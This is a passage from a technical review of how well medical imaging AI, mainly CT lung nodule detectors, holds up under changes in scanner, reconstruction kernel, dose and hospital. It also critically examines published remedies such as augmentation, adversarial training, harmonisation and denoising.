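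The size of the mismatch is uncertain, since the simulated images came from LIDC-IDRI and the real pairs from NLST. The nodules differed as well as the method. Soliman did not calibrate the simulated kernel to any scanner, so a better simulation could come closer. If researchers know the modulation transfer functions (MTFs) of both kernels, they can convert one image into the other by multiplying each spatial frequency by

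$$\frac{\text{MTF}_{\text{new}}(f)}{\text{MTF}_{\text{old}}(f)}$$

Kernel conversion works best from a sharp kernel to a smooth one. In the opposite direction, the smooth kernel's modulation transfer function (MTF) approaches zero at high frequencies, and multiplication cannot restore detail that the kernel has removed. The conversion is also only approximate for iterative and deep learning reconstruction, whose sharpness varies with the contrast and noise in the image.

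### Generic corruptions

Many robustness tests use changes familiar from ordinary photographs, such as blur, random noise and compression, rather than simulating a scanner. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied such changes to 640 wrist radiographs in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*. The scaphoid is a small wrist bone whose fractures can be hard to see. They tested a classifier, which decides whether a cropped image of the bone shows a fracture, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

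The table shows the strongest version of each of four changes. The last column gives the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for an image identical to the original.

| Change | Accuracy | Precision | Share of fractures found | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 1.00 |
| Blur | 72.0% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 0.87 |
| Grey noise | 77.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% | 0.79 |
| JPEG compression | 76.6% | 68.5% | 91.2% | 0.81 |
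| Local contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 93.5% | 53.9% | 0.54 |

Noise and contrast enhancement reduced accuracy by almost the same amount but caused opposite errors. Noise mainly produced false alarms, while contrast enhancement made the classifier miss nearly half of the fractures. Contrast enhancement helps people read radiographs, so a hospital might switch it on without expecting harm. Precision rose as sensitivity fell, so a new threshold might recover some of the missed fractures.

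An altered image's similarity to the original poorly predicted how much accuracy the classifier lost. The classifier was less accurate on blurred images than on contrast-enhanced ones, even though the blurred images were much closer to the originals. Blur removes the thin dark line that reveals a fracture but changes most pixels very little. Across the other changes, the researchers found a strong linear relationship between similarity and accuracy, but only after excluding contrast enhancement.

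The researchers also compared simulated screenshots with real ones. Doctors sometimes share radiographs as screenshots, which have a lower resolution. Accuracy was 81.7% on images shrunk by computation to a width of 600 pixels, and 78.1% on real screenshots of the same width from one viewing program. The program's display processing may account for the difference.

Some benchmarks define the severity of a corruption by how similar the degraded image is to the original. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 40 kinds of image corruption for eight types of medical imaging and adjusted each to five levels of SSIM, from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the most severe. On this scale, the blur in the fracture study would be at level 2 and the contrast enhancement at level 5, although the blur reduced accuracy more. Corruptions with equal SSIM may also differ in how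 often they occur in a hospital.

In Cui and colleagues' segmentation tests, nine of the 15 most harmful corruptions were specific to medical imaging, such as reflections in endoscopy. They conclude that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risks. This is plausible, but 28 of their 40 corruptions are specific to medical imaging, so nine out of 15 is roughly the expected share if these were as harmful as the others. None of the five segmentation datasets in their results consists of CT scans.

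Physics-based simulation has the advantage of a meaningful scale. A hospital planning to halve its dose can calculate how much noise to add to its CT scans. It has no such way to choose a level of noise on the 0 to 255 grey scale of the wrist images, or an SSIM of 0.75. The same problem affects average scores over random corruptions. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define robustness as the probability that a model stays correct when a random change $\delta$ alters the image $x$:

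$$R(x) = \Pr\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

where $f$ is the model and $y$ the correct label. A network that classified 90.7% of clean tissue images correctly scored 77.0% under changes in colour saturation and 40.2% under motion blur. The average over both would depend on how often each occurs, which for a CT detector means the mix of doses, kernels and slice thicknesses at the hospital that uses it.

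## Moving a detector to another hospital

Paired reconstructions and simulated degradation keep the patients and labels fixed, but when a hospital adopts a detector developed elsewhere, the scanner, the patients, their diseases and the people who label the scans all change at once. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model that outlines brain tumours. Its developers train it on research scans from a 3 tesla MRI scanner, mostly of older patients, and a clinic then uses it on 1.5 tesla scans. Both the image quality and the patients' ages differ, and age affects how the brain looks and which types of tumour occur.

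The right remedy for a loss in performance depends on which change caused it. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, recalibrating a model's outputs can often correct for a change in disease frequency, but only if nothing else has changed. Some methods that correct for a new scanner fail when disease frequency has changed.

### How often performance falls

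*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms from 83 studies and found that 70 performed worse on external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, including 21 for which it fell by at least 0.10. The size of the drop was not associated with any study characteristic the reviewers examined. The external datasets were typically small. The reviewers advise caution about algorithms that scored higher on external data, since the cause may be an unrepresentative test set or training data leaking into it.

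A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall in performance of 6% across 77 studies, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six suitable studies of CT and MRI, with a median fall of about 0.03 in the area under the curve. In one of them, a network that detects neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The external patients were older people with injuries, so age may have affected the result as much as the scanner did.

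The evidence on lung nodule detectors is less clear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning in Thoracic Oncology*, pooled results from 48 studies, using average sensitivity at seven false-positive rates as the score, as in LUNA16. Whether a test was internal or external made a significant difference in an analysis of the best algorithm on each of 16 datasets, but not in a larger analysis of 64 algorithms. The mean scores were 79% and 85% respectively, but the gap between them doesn't measure how much performance drops on external data, because both analyses mix internal and external tests.

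Some studies also compare a detector's results on new data with its results on the training data, which can overstate the effect of moving it to another hospital. *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 86.2% on the training data and 73.7% on independent test data. A detector can partly memorise its training scans, so some of this 12.5-point drop would probably have occurred even with new patients from the same hospitals. The study's sensitivity and F1 scores imply that precision rose slightly, from about 62% to 66%. Some of the lost sensitivity may therefore come from lower confidence scores, which a new threshold could correct.

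### Comparing with a locally trained detector

Even with a proper baseline, a lower score at a new hospital may only mean that its scans are harder or its labels worse. A detector trained on the new hospital's own scans gives some idea of what score is achievable there. If $M_{A \to B}$ is the score on dataset B of a detector trained on dataset A, the drop splits into two parts:

$$M_{A \to A} - M_{A \to B} = \left(M_{A \to A} - M_{B \to B}\right) + \left(M_{B \to B} - M_{A \to B}\right)$$

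The difference $M_{A \to A} - M_{B \to B}$ measures how much harder B is than A when each has its own detector. The difference $M_{B \to B} - M_{A \to B}$ is the transfer loss, which is the performance lost at B by using A's detector instead of B's own.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SGDA*, provide the numbers for such a calculation, although their main aim was to build a detector that works on several datasets. They used four collections of chest CT scans:

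| Dataset | Scans with labelled nodules | Nodules per scan | Slice spacing | Nodules under 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PN9 | 8,796 | 4.6 | 1 mm (resampled) | 12% |
| LUNA16 | 601 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 mm | 23% |
| Tianchi | 800 | 1.6 | 0.3 to 2.5 mm | 17% |
| Russian set | 364 | 5.1 | 0.4 to 0.8 mm | 30% |

A detector trained on PN9 had a LUNA16-style average sensitivity of 64.46% on PN9. The next table compares its score on each of the other datasets with the score of a detector trained on that dataset.

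| Test set | PN9 detector | Local detector | Drop from 64.46 | Due to difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA16 | 59.56 | 77.71 | 4.90 | −13.25 | 18.15 |
| Tianchi | 58.84 | 68.23 | 5.62 | −3.77 | 9.39 |
| Russian set | 20.77 | 37.19 | 43.69 | 27.27 | 16.42 |

The PN9 detector's score fell by only 5 points on LUNA16, but this greatly understates the transfer loss because LUNA16 is an easier dataset. A local detector scored 18 points higher there than the PN9 detector. On the Russian set the score fell by 44 points, more than half of which reflects the difficulty of the dataset. The transfer loss there was slightly smaller than on LUNA16 in points, but larger in proportion. The PN9 detector achieved 56% of the local detector's score on the Russian set, compared with 77% on LUNA16 and 86% on Tianchi.

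These figures are rough because the PN9 detector was a network called SANet, while the local ones were NoduleNets. If SANet is generally 5 points weaker than NoduleNet, every transfer loss in the table is 5 points too high. Xu and colleagues also do not say whether the PN9 detector and the local detectors were tested on the same scans. The local detectors were tested on a fifth of each dataset, or about 240 nodules for LUNA16, so chance could move a score by about 5 points. The 18-point loss on LUNA16 is too large to be chance, but the 9-point loss on Tianchi is less certain. The researchers also ran cross-tests with NoduleNet alone, and detectors trained on other datasets usually did worse than local ones, but they published those results only as a chart.

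The Russian set was the exception in those tests, since its local detector did no better than detectors trained elsewhere. No version of NoduleNet in the paper scored above 42.5 on it, whatever the training data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of scans and the many small nodules. Small nodules cannot be the whole explanation, because 70% of the Russian nodules are 5 mm or larger. A detector that missed every smaller nodule and found the rest at the average rate for LUNA16 would still score about 54. A shortage of training scans would not explain why detectors trained on other datasets also did badly. Thick slices do not explain the low scores either, because the Russian scans have fine spacing. Missing or inconsistent labels are a plausible cause, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

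Labelling differences probably also contributed to the loss on LUNA16. LUNA16's official rules ignore marks on disputed nodules, but Xu and colleagues counted every mark outside a labelled nodule as a false positive. A detector trained on PN9, which has its own labelling rules and nine classes of nodule, may mark many disputed findings and be penalised for each. A detector trained on LUNA16 learns how its nodules are labelled as well as how its scans look. The transfer loss therefore still combines the effects of acquisition, patients and annotation, and separating them requires more information about the images and lesions.

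### Scanner and lesion mix in mammography

Garrucho and colleagues trained eight detectors to find breast masses in mammograms, using 2,864 images from Hologic machines in Britain. They then tested the detectors on other Hologic images and on five further groups of images. Three of these groups came from the same British database as the training images but were taken on Siemens, GE and Philips machines. The other two were the Portuguese collections INbreast and BCDR.

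All eight detectors found 90 to 96% of masses in new Hologic images, at 0.75 false positives per image. In GE images they found 25 to 78%. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, fell from 90% on Hologic images to 32% on Philips images. A good score on images from a familiar manufacturer was therefore a poor predictor of performance on another manufacturer's images.

To find out how much of the loss came from the images, the researchers took the most robust detector, Deformable DETR, and standardised the brightness of its input. The method learns a typical brightness histogram from the training images, then stretches or compresses the grey levels of each new image to match it. The table shows sensitivity at 0.75 false positives per image. For the last column, the researchers retrained the detector on standardised images.

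| Test images | Masses | Original images | Standardised brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (same source as training) | not given for the test split | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Siemens | 126 | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| GE | 85 | 77.1% | 93.4% |
| Philips | 419 | 80.4% | 89.6% |
| INbreast | 116 | 85.8% | 96.9% |
| BCDR | 199 | 73.2% | 72.9% |

Standardising the brightness does not change the patients or the labels, so the recovery on GE, Philips and INbreast is good evidence that acquisition shift caused much of the loss there. Performance on BCDR did not recover. The scanner is unlikely to be the reason, because INbreast and BCDR used the same Siemens model. BCDR images come in a format with fewer grey levels, which may have had some effect.

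The masses also differed: 55% were benign in BCDR, compared with 9% in the Hologic images, and 15% were smaller than 5 mm, compared with under 1%. A later version of the detector, with further changes to its training, found 88.8% of the malignant masses in BCDR but only 56.4% of the benign masses and 27.6% of the masses smaller than 5 mm.

These figures allow a simple correction for lesion mix. If $s_k$ is the sensitivity for lesions of type $k$ at the new hospital, and $q_k$ is the share of that type at the old one, the sensitivity with the old mix would be

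$$S = \sum_k q_k s_k$$

The detector found 73% of the masses in BCDR, compared with 95% on Hologic images. If BCDR had the Hologic mix of 9% benign and 91% malignant masses, the detector would have found 0.09 × 56.4% + 0.91 × 88.8% = 86%, so the higher share of benign masses in BCDR could account for more than half of the gap. Applying the Hologic mix of sizes instead gives 81%. Because small masses may often be benign, the two corrections overlap and should not be added together.

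The same detector found every benign mass in INbreast, so being benign does not explain why the masses in BCDR were hard to find. Most of the small masses it missed in BCDR had calcifications in or around them, and the researchers suggest that the training images had few masses of this kind. After further training on a fifth of the BCDR images, the detector found most of the small masses it had missed, which supports that explanation.

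The brightness result may not apply to CT. Manufacturers process mammograms differently and the grey levels have no common scale, whereas CT scanners all use Hounsfield units. CT images from a new hospital are more likely to differ in noise, sharpness and slice thickness than in grey-level scale, and changing the grey levels cannot correct those differences.

### Dividing the loss by calculation

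Hospitals rarely have a correction that changes only one factor. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, instead estimate the share of each cause statistically. They ask how far performance would fall if only the images changed ($\Delta_{\text{acq}}$), if only the annotation changed ($\Delta_{\text{ann}}$), and if both did ($\Delta_{\text{both}}$). The separate effects may not add up to the total, so the method averages over the two possible orders of change (the Shapley value):

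$$\phi_{\text{acq}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Delta_{\text{acq}} + \left(\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{ann}}\right)\right]$$

Suppose a detector loses 4 points when only the scanner changes, 3 when only the annotators change, and 10 when both do. The scanner change then accounts for (4 + (10 − 3)) / 2 = 5.5 points of the combined loss, and the annotator change accounts for (3 + (10 − 4)) / 2 = 4.5 points.

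Nobody has real data in which only one of these factors changed, so the method gives more weight to those cases from the old hospital that resemble the new one. It trains a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a case comes from the new hospital, the weight is

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of cases. With equal numbers, a case with $p = 0.8$ counts four times. This works only if the old hospital has some cases like the new ones. No weighting of 1 mm scans can imitate a 5 mm scan.

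Gordaliza and colleagues tested the method on models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI, using data from 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. When they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, the method attributed 7.4 points of the drop in Dice score to differences in annotation and 1.6 to differences in image acquisition. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, it attributed 6.5 points to acquisition and 2.6 to annotation.

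Both times, the method attributed the larger share to the expected cause, but the spread of the estimates was larger than their average in every case. The 1.6 points for acquisition came from an experiment meant to change only the annotator, so a share of that size may be an error of the method. The model of causes doesn't separate out differences between the centres' patients, and probably counts some of them as acquisition. The researchers suggest checking the method on synthetic data with known true shares. For CT, paired reconstructions could serve the same purpose, since their true shares for annotation and patients are zero.

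The choice of patients can greatly affect a detector's score, even at the same hospital. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) evaluated a network that recognises lung lesions in chest radiographs. The area under the curve was 0.756 on the standard test set, 0.720 after reweighting the patients and 0.598 on a matched set of patients. The total drop of 0.16, with no change to the network, is larger than the 0.10 drop that Yu, Mohajer and Eng called substantial. A hospital that sees few obviously healthy people could therefore get a much lower score than the developer did, even with the same scanner.

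### Two commercial products on routine scans

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the products they buy, so tests of those products on ordinary patients are especially relevant. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) tested two products on 102 routine chest CT scans from a Japanese university hospital. The scans had 5 mm slices and contained 353 nodules or larger masses. Two radiologists read the same scans.

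| Reader or product | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | False positives per scan | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% (86.8 to 93.0%) | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Radiologist B | 94.3% (91.4 to 96.3%) | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| Lung Nodule Detection (Fujifilm) | 89.2% (85.6 to 92.1%) | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| Plus.Lung.Nodule (Plusman) | 80.2% (75.7 to 84.0%) | 7.97 | 25.8% |

The Fujifilm product found almost as many lesions as Radiologist A but made more than three times as many false marks. The false marks included branching vessels, joints between ribs and breastbone, and fluid between the lobes of the lung. The Plusman product missed more lesions and was especially weak on masses of 30 mm or more, which a radiologist would rarely overlook.

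Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the thick slices and the patients' other lung diseases lowered the products' sensitivity, because developers typically train such products on thin-slice screening scans. They point out that Fukumoto, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection*, got good results with the Fujifilm product on low-dose screening scans. But the two studies differed in dose, slice thickness and patients. Watanabe and colleagues did not run the products on thin slices from the same patients, so their study cannot show how much the thick slices lowered sensitivity.

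Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, correctly conclude that the results do not establish that radiologists are better in general. They also say the results show that performance may deteriorate in routine imaging. That is a reasonable guess, but the results cannot show it without a thin-slice comparison.

The choice of patients also limits the results. The researchers selected people with confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including cancer that had spread to the lungs. Six of the 102 patients had 138 of the 353 lesions, an average of 23 each. Missing every lesion in one such patient would lower a product's sensitivity by 6.5 percentage points, so the true uncertainty is greater than the confidence intervals indicate. The high number of lesions per patient also raises precision. With the same sensitivity and false-positive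 rate but only 1.3 nodules per scan, as in LUNA16, the Fujifilm product's precision would be about 18% rather than 37%.

The reference standard depended partly on the readers and products. One expert marked the scans, then a second reviewed them with access to the marks of both radiologists and both products. This helps catch lesions that the first expert missed, but a lesion that nobody marked was probably not counted, which would make every sensitivity too high. The size limits also favoured Fujifilm. The researchers used the limits of Fujifilm's product, 3 mm for solid nodules and 5 mm for ground-glass ones, whereas Plusman's product marks nodules from 2 mm. Some of Plusman's false positives were therefore probably real nodules that were too small to count.

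Correcting for lesion mix helps to compare this hospital with another. Higashibori and colleagues, whose study of slice thickness also tested a Fujifilm product, measured a sensitivity of only 79.8% on 5 mm slices. More than half of their nodules were subsolid, compared with fewer than 10% in the study by Watanabe and colleagues. With Watanabe's mix, the product's sensitivities for solid nodules (92.0%) and subsolid ones (69.0%) would have averaged

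$$0.904 \times 92.0\% + 0.096 \times 69.0\% = 89.8\%$$

which is very close to the 89.2% that Watanabe and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, because the nodule sizes, the reference standards and possibly the software versions differed. But it shows that lesion mix alone could explain a difference of nine points between two hospitals. It does not explain the false positives, which were 2.8 per scan in the earlier study and 5.28 in the later one.

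The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the thick slices lowered sensitivity. With Watanabe's mix, Higashibori and colleagues' results on 1 mm slices give a sensitivity of 96%. Thin slices might therefore have raised the Fujifilm product's sensitivity by about six points, to roughly the level that Radiologist B reached on thick slices. The radiologists would probably have found more nodules on thin slices too.

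## Making detectors more robust

Developers can make a detector more robust by changing its training data or its network. Hospitals can change the images, either by converting finished scans with software or by choosing better reconstruction settings. Many of the published gains are for classifiers or segmentation models rather than detectors, and only some were measured on real scans.

### Augmentation

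Augmentation means altering training images while keeping their labels. Each time a nodule comes up in training, software applies alterations such as added noise or blur, each at a random strength. The network then has to recognise the same nodule in many slightly different images.

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Hsu, Shen and Bui report a large gain from augmenting the training images. They trained a network on LIDC-IDRI scans, adding noise, rotating and rescaling the images, and reslicing them to imitate other slice thicknesses. On 158 scans from their own institution, the University of California, Los Angeles, the area under the curve was 0.78 without augmentation and 0.955 with it.

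The network is only the second stage of a detector. Simpler software first proposed about 26 candidates per scan, and the network then classified each one as a nodule or not. Augmentation raised its accuracy on these 4,096 candidates from 74% to 94.2%. At 74%, it made about 1,065 errors. At most 158 of these can be missed nodules, so it made at least 5.7 false marks per scan. With augmentation, it made at most 1.5.

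The study does not show how much of the gain came from noise and reslicing, because the reported result is for all the augmentations combined. Rotation and rescaling are common in ordinary training, so a developer who already uses them would probably gain less.

Augmentation can also imitate a change of kernel. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* lists random smoothing, noise and sharpening among its alterations. The sharpening formula is

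$$I_{\text{out}} = I_{\text{in}} + \alpha\left(I_{\text{in}} - f(I_{\text{in}})\right)$$

where $f$ blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 3.0 and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 5. Subtracting the blurred image leaves the fine detail, so the formula multiplies fine detail by $1 + \alpha$.

The formula exaggerates how much a real kernel changes coarser detail, including much of the shape of a small nodule. Ichikawa and colleagues found that switching from an ordinary lung kernel to an edge-enhancing one multiplied contrast by 3.9 at 0.5 cycles per millimetre, but only by 1.4 at 0.25. With $\alpha = 2.9$ and pixels of 0.7 mm, the formula multiplies contrast by about 3.9 at both frequencies.

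A more physical method is FBPAug, one of several remedies described in *Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency* (Shimovolos, Shushko and colleagues, 2022). It computes projections from the finished image, filters them with a randomly chosen kernel, and projects them back into an image. This needs no extra scans, but the conversion loses some detail, and the kernels are approximations because manufacturers' kernels are unavailable.

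### Adversarial examples and difficult nodules

Networks often learn little from random alterations because they are too easy. In *No Surprises*, Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020) searched for difficult ones instead. Their nodule detector, developed at Siemens Healthineers, proposes candidates in one stage and rejects false positives in a second. They changed only the second stage's training.

The search starts from a training image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the network's error as large as possible:

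$$\delta \leftarrow P_\epsilon\left(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\nabla_\delta L$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. $P_\epsilon$ brings $\delta$ back within the size limit $\epsilon$ if a step goes too far. After several steps, the network may reject a nodule image that looks almost unchanged to a person.

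The researchers used this search to produce noise that hides real nodules and noise that the network mistakes for a nodule. They also applied it to a generator that draws artificial nodules from a short list of numbers. Changing those numbers, rather than the pixels, produced nodules that were difficult for the network, many of them small and hazy.

The retrained detector was then tested on 174 difficult scans from a private collection and 272 scans from NLST. The scores in the table are LUNA16-style average sensitivities for nodules of at least 6 mm. The last three columns come from a separate stress test and show the network's mean confidence on image patches that contain a nodule.

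| Added to training | Private scans | NLST scans | Confidence, no added noise | Confidence, strong photon noise | Confidence, adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% | 83.6% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Difficult artificial nodules | 91.2% | 87.9% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Random photon noise | 92.0% | 86.3% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial noise | 90.1% | 85.6% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

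Performance in the stress test did not predict performance on real scans. Training with adversarial noise left the network almost unaffected by every kind of added noise, but it improved the real-scan scores the least. Training with random photon noise barely helped against strong photon noise, but it gave the best score in the table on the private scans.

The gains on real scans are also uncertain. The NLST set has only 131 nodules, and three versions of the detector without augmentation scored between 80.6% and 83.6% on it, so a gain of two or three points could be due to chance. The gain of 4.3 points from difficult artificial nodules is more convincing, and almost all of it came at the low false-positive rates on the FROC curve. At 1/8 of a false positive per scan, sensitivity rose from 54% to 74%, but at eight false positives per scan it fell slightly, from 95.7% to 94.8%. The network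 became better at ranking nodules above other structures but did not find more nodules overall.

The method has some drawbacks. Liu and colleagues generated almost 390,000 artificial nodule images for this experiment. The network trained on adversarial noise also became slightly more likely to mistake healthy tissue for a nodule (mean confidence 0.19 instead of 0.14). They computed the adversarial training images by attacking the original network, so a new attack aimed at the retrained one might still succeed.

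### Checking simulated noise against repeat scans

Simulated noise can closely match real noise if researchers calibrate it on the same scanner. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, studied a network that identifies the body region in a CT slice. This task is much easier than detecting lesions, but it allowed them to scan a phantom repeatedly.

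Researchers scanned the phantom 20 times at 25 milliampere-seconds and subtracted the average image from each scan, which left only noise. They measured the power spectrum of this noise in small patches and generated random noise with the same spectrum. The network's errors on 1,000 simulated images per body region agreed with its errors on 150 real repeat scans. At this low dose, noise changed the network's answer for 57.3% of the chest images and none of the abdominal ones.

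The researchers then retrained the network on simulated images that had caused errors, and the problem largely disappeared within two rounds. But they had also trained 100 copies of the network with identical data and settings, and only 14 had a robustness problem at this dose. Training a new network from scratch, without these images, would therefore usually have avoided the problem. If a study compares one network trained with augmentation to one trained without it, random variation between training runs can easily look like a benefit of augmentation.

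### Harmonising scans

Harmonisation converts each scan to a reference condition before the detector processes it, without changing the detector. In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on 100 low-dose chest scans from a Siemens scanner. They simulated 25% and 10% of the original dose in the raw data and reconstructed each scan at all three doses with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel, which gave nine versions. The methods had to convert eight of these to the ninth, which had the original dose and the medium kernel.

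Two of the methods used conventional image processing. Two others were convolutional networks trained to minimise the average difference in brightness from the reference image. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which add a second network trained to distinguish converted images from real reference images. The first network is trained both to match the reference and to produce images that the second network misclassifies as real.

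The convolutional networks produced the images closest to the reference. In the hardest case, the sharp kernel at 10% of the dose, they raised the structural similarity from 0.22 to 0.75. The researchers also measured whether numerical features of the lung, such as texture, had the same values after conversion, using the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

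Here $x$ and $y$ are a feature's values in the two versions, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance. The coefficient is 1 only if the values are identical. Across conditions, it averaged 0.97 for features based on brightness but only 0.50 for those based on texture. After conversion, GANs gave the best results, with coefficients of 0.97 for these standard features and 0.84 for features computed by a neural network.

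Convolutional networks and GANs probably differ because many detailed images can fit the same noisy input. A smooth compromise between those images gives the smallest average error but loses texture. A GAN restores realistic texture, but some of that texture comes from its training data. Yadav and colleagues recommend convolutional networks for images that people will read and GANs for machine learning. However, they did not run a detector, and they trained and tested the networks on scans from a single scanner, so the benefit for detection is unknown.

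Other researchers have extended harmonisation to several manufacturers. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* describes a network that learns from paired reconstructions when available and otherwise from different patients' scans. *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial* combines kernel conversion with resampling, and fills in anatomy beyond the edge of a narrow field of view. A detector should ignore the filled-in areas, because a network has predicted their contents. Both papers evaluate their methods using quantitative measurements rather than detection.

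The most direct evidence for detection comes from converting slice thickness. Jeong and colleagues found that artificial 1 mm slices raised the product's sensitivity, as described earlier, and also made it better at separating the 355 scans with nodules from the 332 without. The area under the curve rose from 0.867 to 0.902, so the conversion did more than increase the number of marks.

### Denoisers also have training conditions

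A hospital could also denoise scans before a detector processes them, but a denoising network can itself fail when scan settings differ from those in its training data. In *Performance of a deep learning-based CT image denoising method*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues trained one network design on different versions of the same patients' scans, changing the kernel, slice thickness or dose one at a time.

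Slice thickness made little difference, but the kernel made a large one. A network trained on smooth-kernel images left fine-grained, checkerboard-like noise in sharp-kernel images. It also smoothed the anatomy too much, and some small features disappeared. A network trained on sharp-kernel images left smooth-kernel images much noisier than one trained on smooth-kernel images did.

The noise power spectrum explains this pattern. Within a slice, the kernel changes the frequencies at which noise occurs, while dose and slice thickness mainly change its strength. Smooth-kernel images contain almost no high-frequency noise, so a network trained on them never learns to remove it.

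The field of view can cause the same problem, because a denoiser processes pixels without information about their physical size. Noise at 0.4 cycles per millimetre has 0.28 cycles per pixel in a 360 mm field and 0.20 in a 250 mm field, so the same noise is coarser, measured in pixels, in the narrower field. Zeng and colleagues cite a study by Huber and colleagues in which a denoiser performed worse when the field of view or kernel differed from its training data, but not when the slice thickness differed.

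Training on several doses helped at higher doses and made little difference at the lowest. Zeng and colleagues produced the intermediate doses by mixing full-dose images $x_f$ with simulated quarter-dose images $x_q$:

$$x = x_f + a\,(x_q - x_f)$$

They varied $a$ from 0.5 to 1.2 and calculated that this covered doses from 17 to 80% of the full dose, treating the noise in the two images as independent. If the quarter-dose image is the full-dose scan with extra noise, as is usual in such simulations, both images contain the original noise. The relative dose is then $1/(1 + 3a^2)$, which gives a narrower range of 19 to 57%.

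Denoising did not always make lesions easier to detect. One study used a mathematical observer to look for faint disks in a simulated phantom. Denoising helped with a 10 mm disk, even when the denoising network had been trained on the wrong kernel, but made almost no difference for 3 and 5 mm disks. A hospital that adds a denoiser to help a detector find small, faint lesions may therefore gain very little.

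Denoisers can also score higher on simulated noise than on real noise. In *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data*, a network trained on simulated noise scored 3 decibels lower on measured projections than on simulated ones, meaning about twice the squared error. A smaller network scored almost 22 decibels lower. Both networks still denoised measured projections better when trained on simulated noise than when trained on measured noise. Simulated noise was therefore useful for training, but testing on it overstated how well the networks performed on real noise.

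Training on images from a wider range of scanners and settings should make detectors more robust. *Feasibility of AI-Denoised Ultra-Low-Dose CT for Detection of Acute Pelvic and Hip Fractures* reports that ClariCT.AI, a commercial denoiser, was trained on more than a million images covering 24 scanner models and 2,100 combinations of settings. The study tested the denoiser with human readers rather than an AI detector.

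### Matching features across kernels

Instead of converting the image, a developer can train the network to ignore the kernel. Shimovolos and colleagues did this for segmentation of COVID-19 lesions in the lungs. They had outlines of lesions only for smooth-kernel scans, but they also had unlabelled paired reconstructions. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network outlines lesions in a labelled smooth-kernel slice, and the software computes the usual segmentation loss.
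2. The network processes both versions of an unlabelled pair.
3. The software compares the network's internal feature maps for the two versions and computes the mean squared difference.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce both quantities together.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{seg}} + \alpha \left\| h(x) - h(\tilde{x}) \right\|^2$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the two versions, $h$ gives the feature maps, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of matching them. The second term alone would be easy to satisfy with a network that produces the same features for every image. The segmentation loss prevents this because the network still needs useful features to find lesions.

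Training the network to match features raised the Dice score between its outlines on smooth and sharp versions of the same scan from 0.46 to 0.80. Accuracy on labelled sharp-kernel scans improved much less, from 0.56 to 0.64. This difference matters because outlines that agree perfectly can still be wrong.

The method also gave better results than FBPAug and adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to identify the kernel from the first network's features, and the first is trained to produce features that prevent this. The method's main drawback is that it needs paired reconstructions, but these don't have to be annotated. A developer of nodule detectors could use the pairs in NLST.

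Shimovolos and colleagues expect the method to extend to detection, but they did not test this. The method might help a detection product's later steps more than the detector itself, since the sharp kernel mainly disrupted classification in the product that Mao and colleagues tested. Pairs from one manufacturer might also help with others, since Soliman found that kernel changes shift a detector's features in similar directions for four manufacturers.

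### Domain attention

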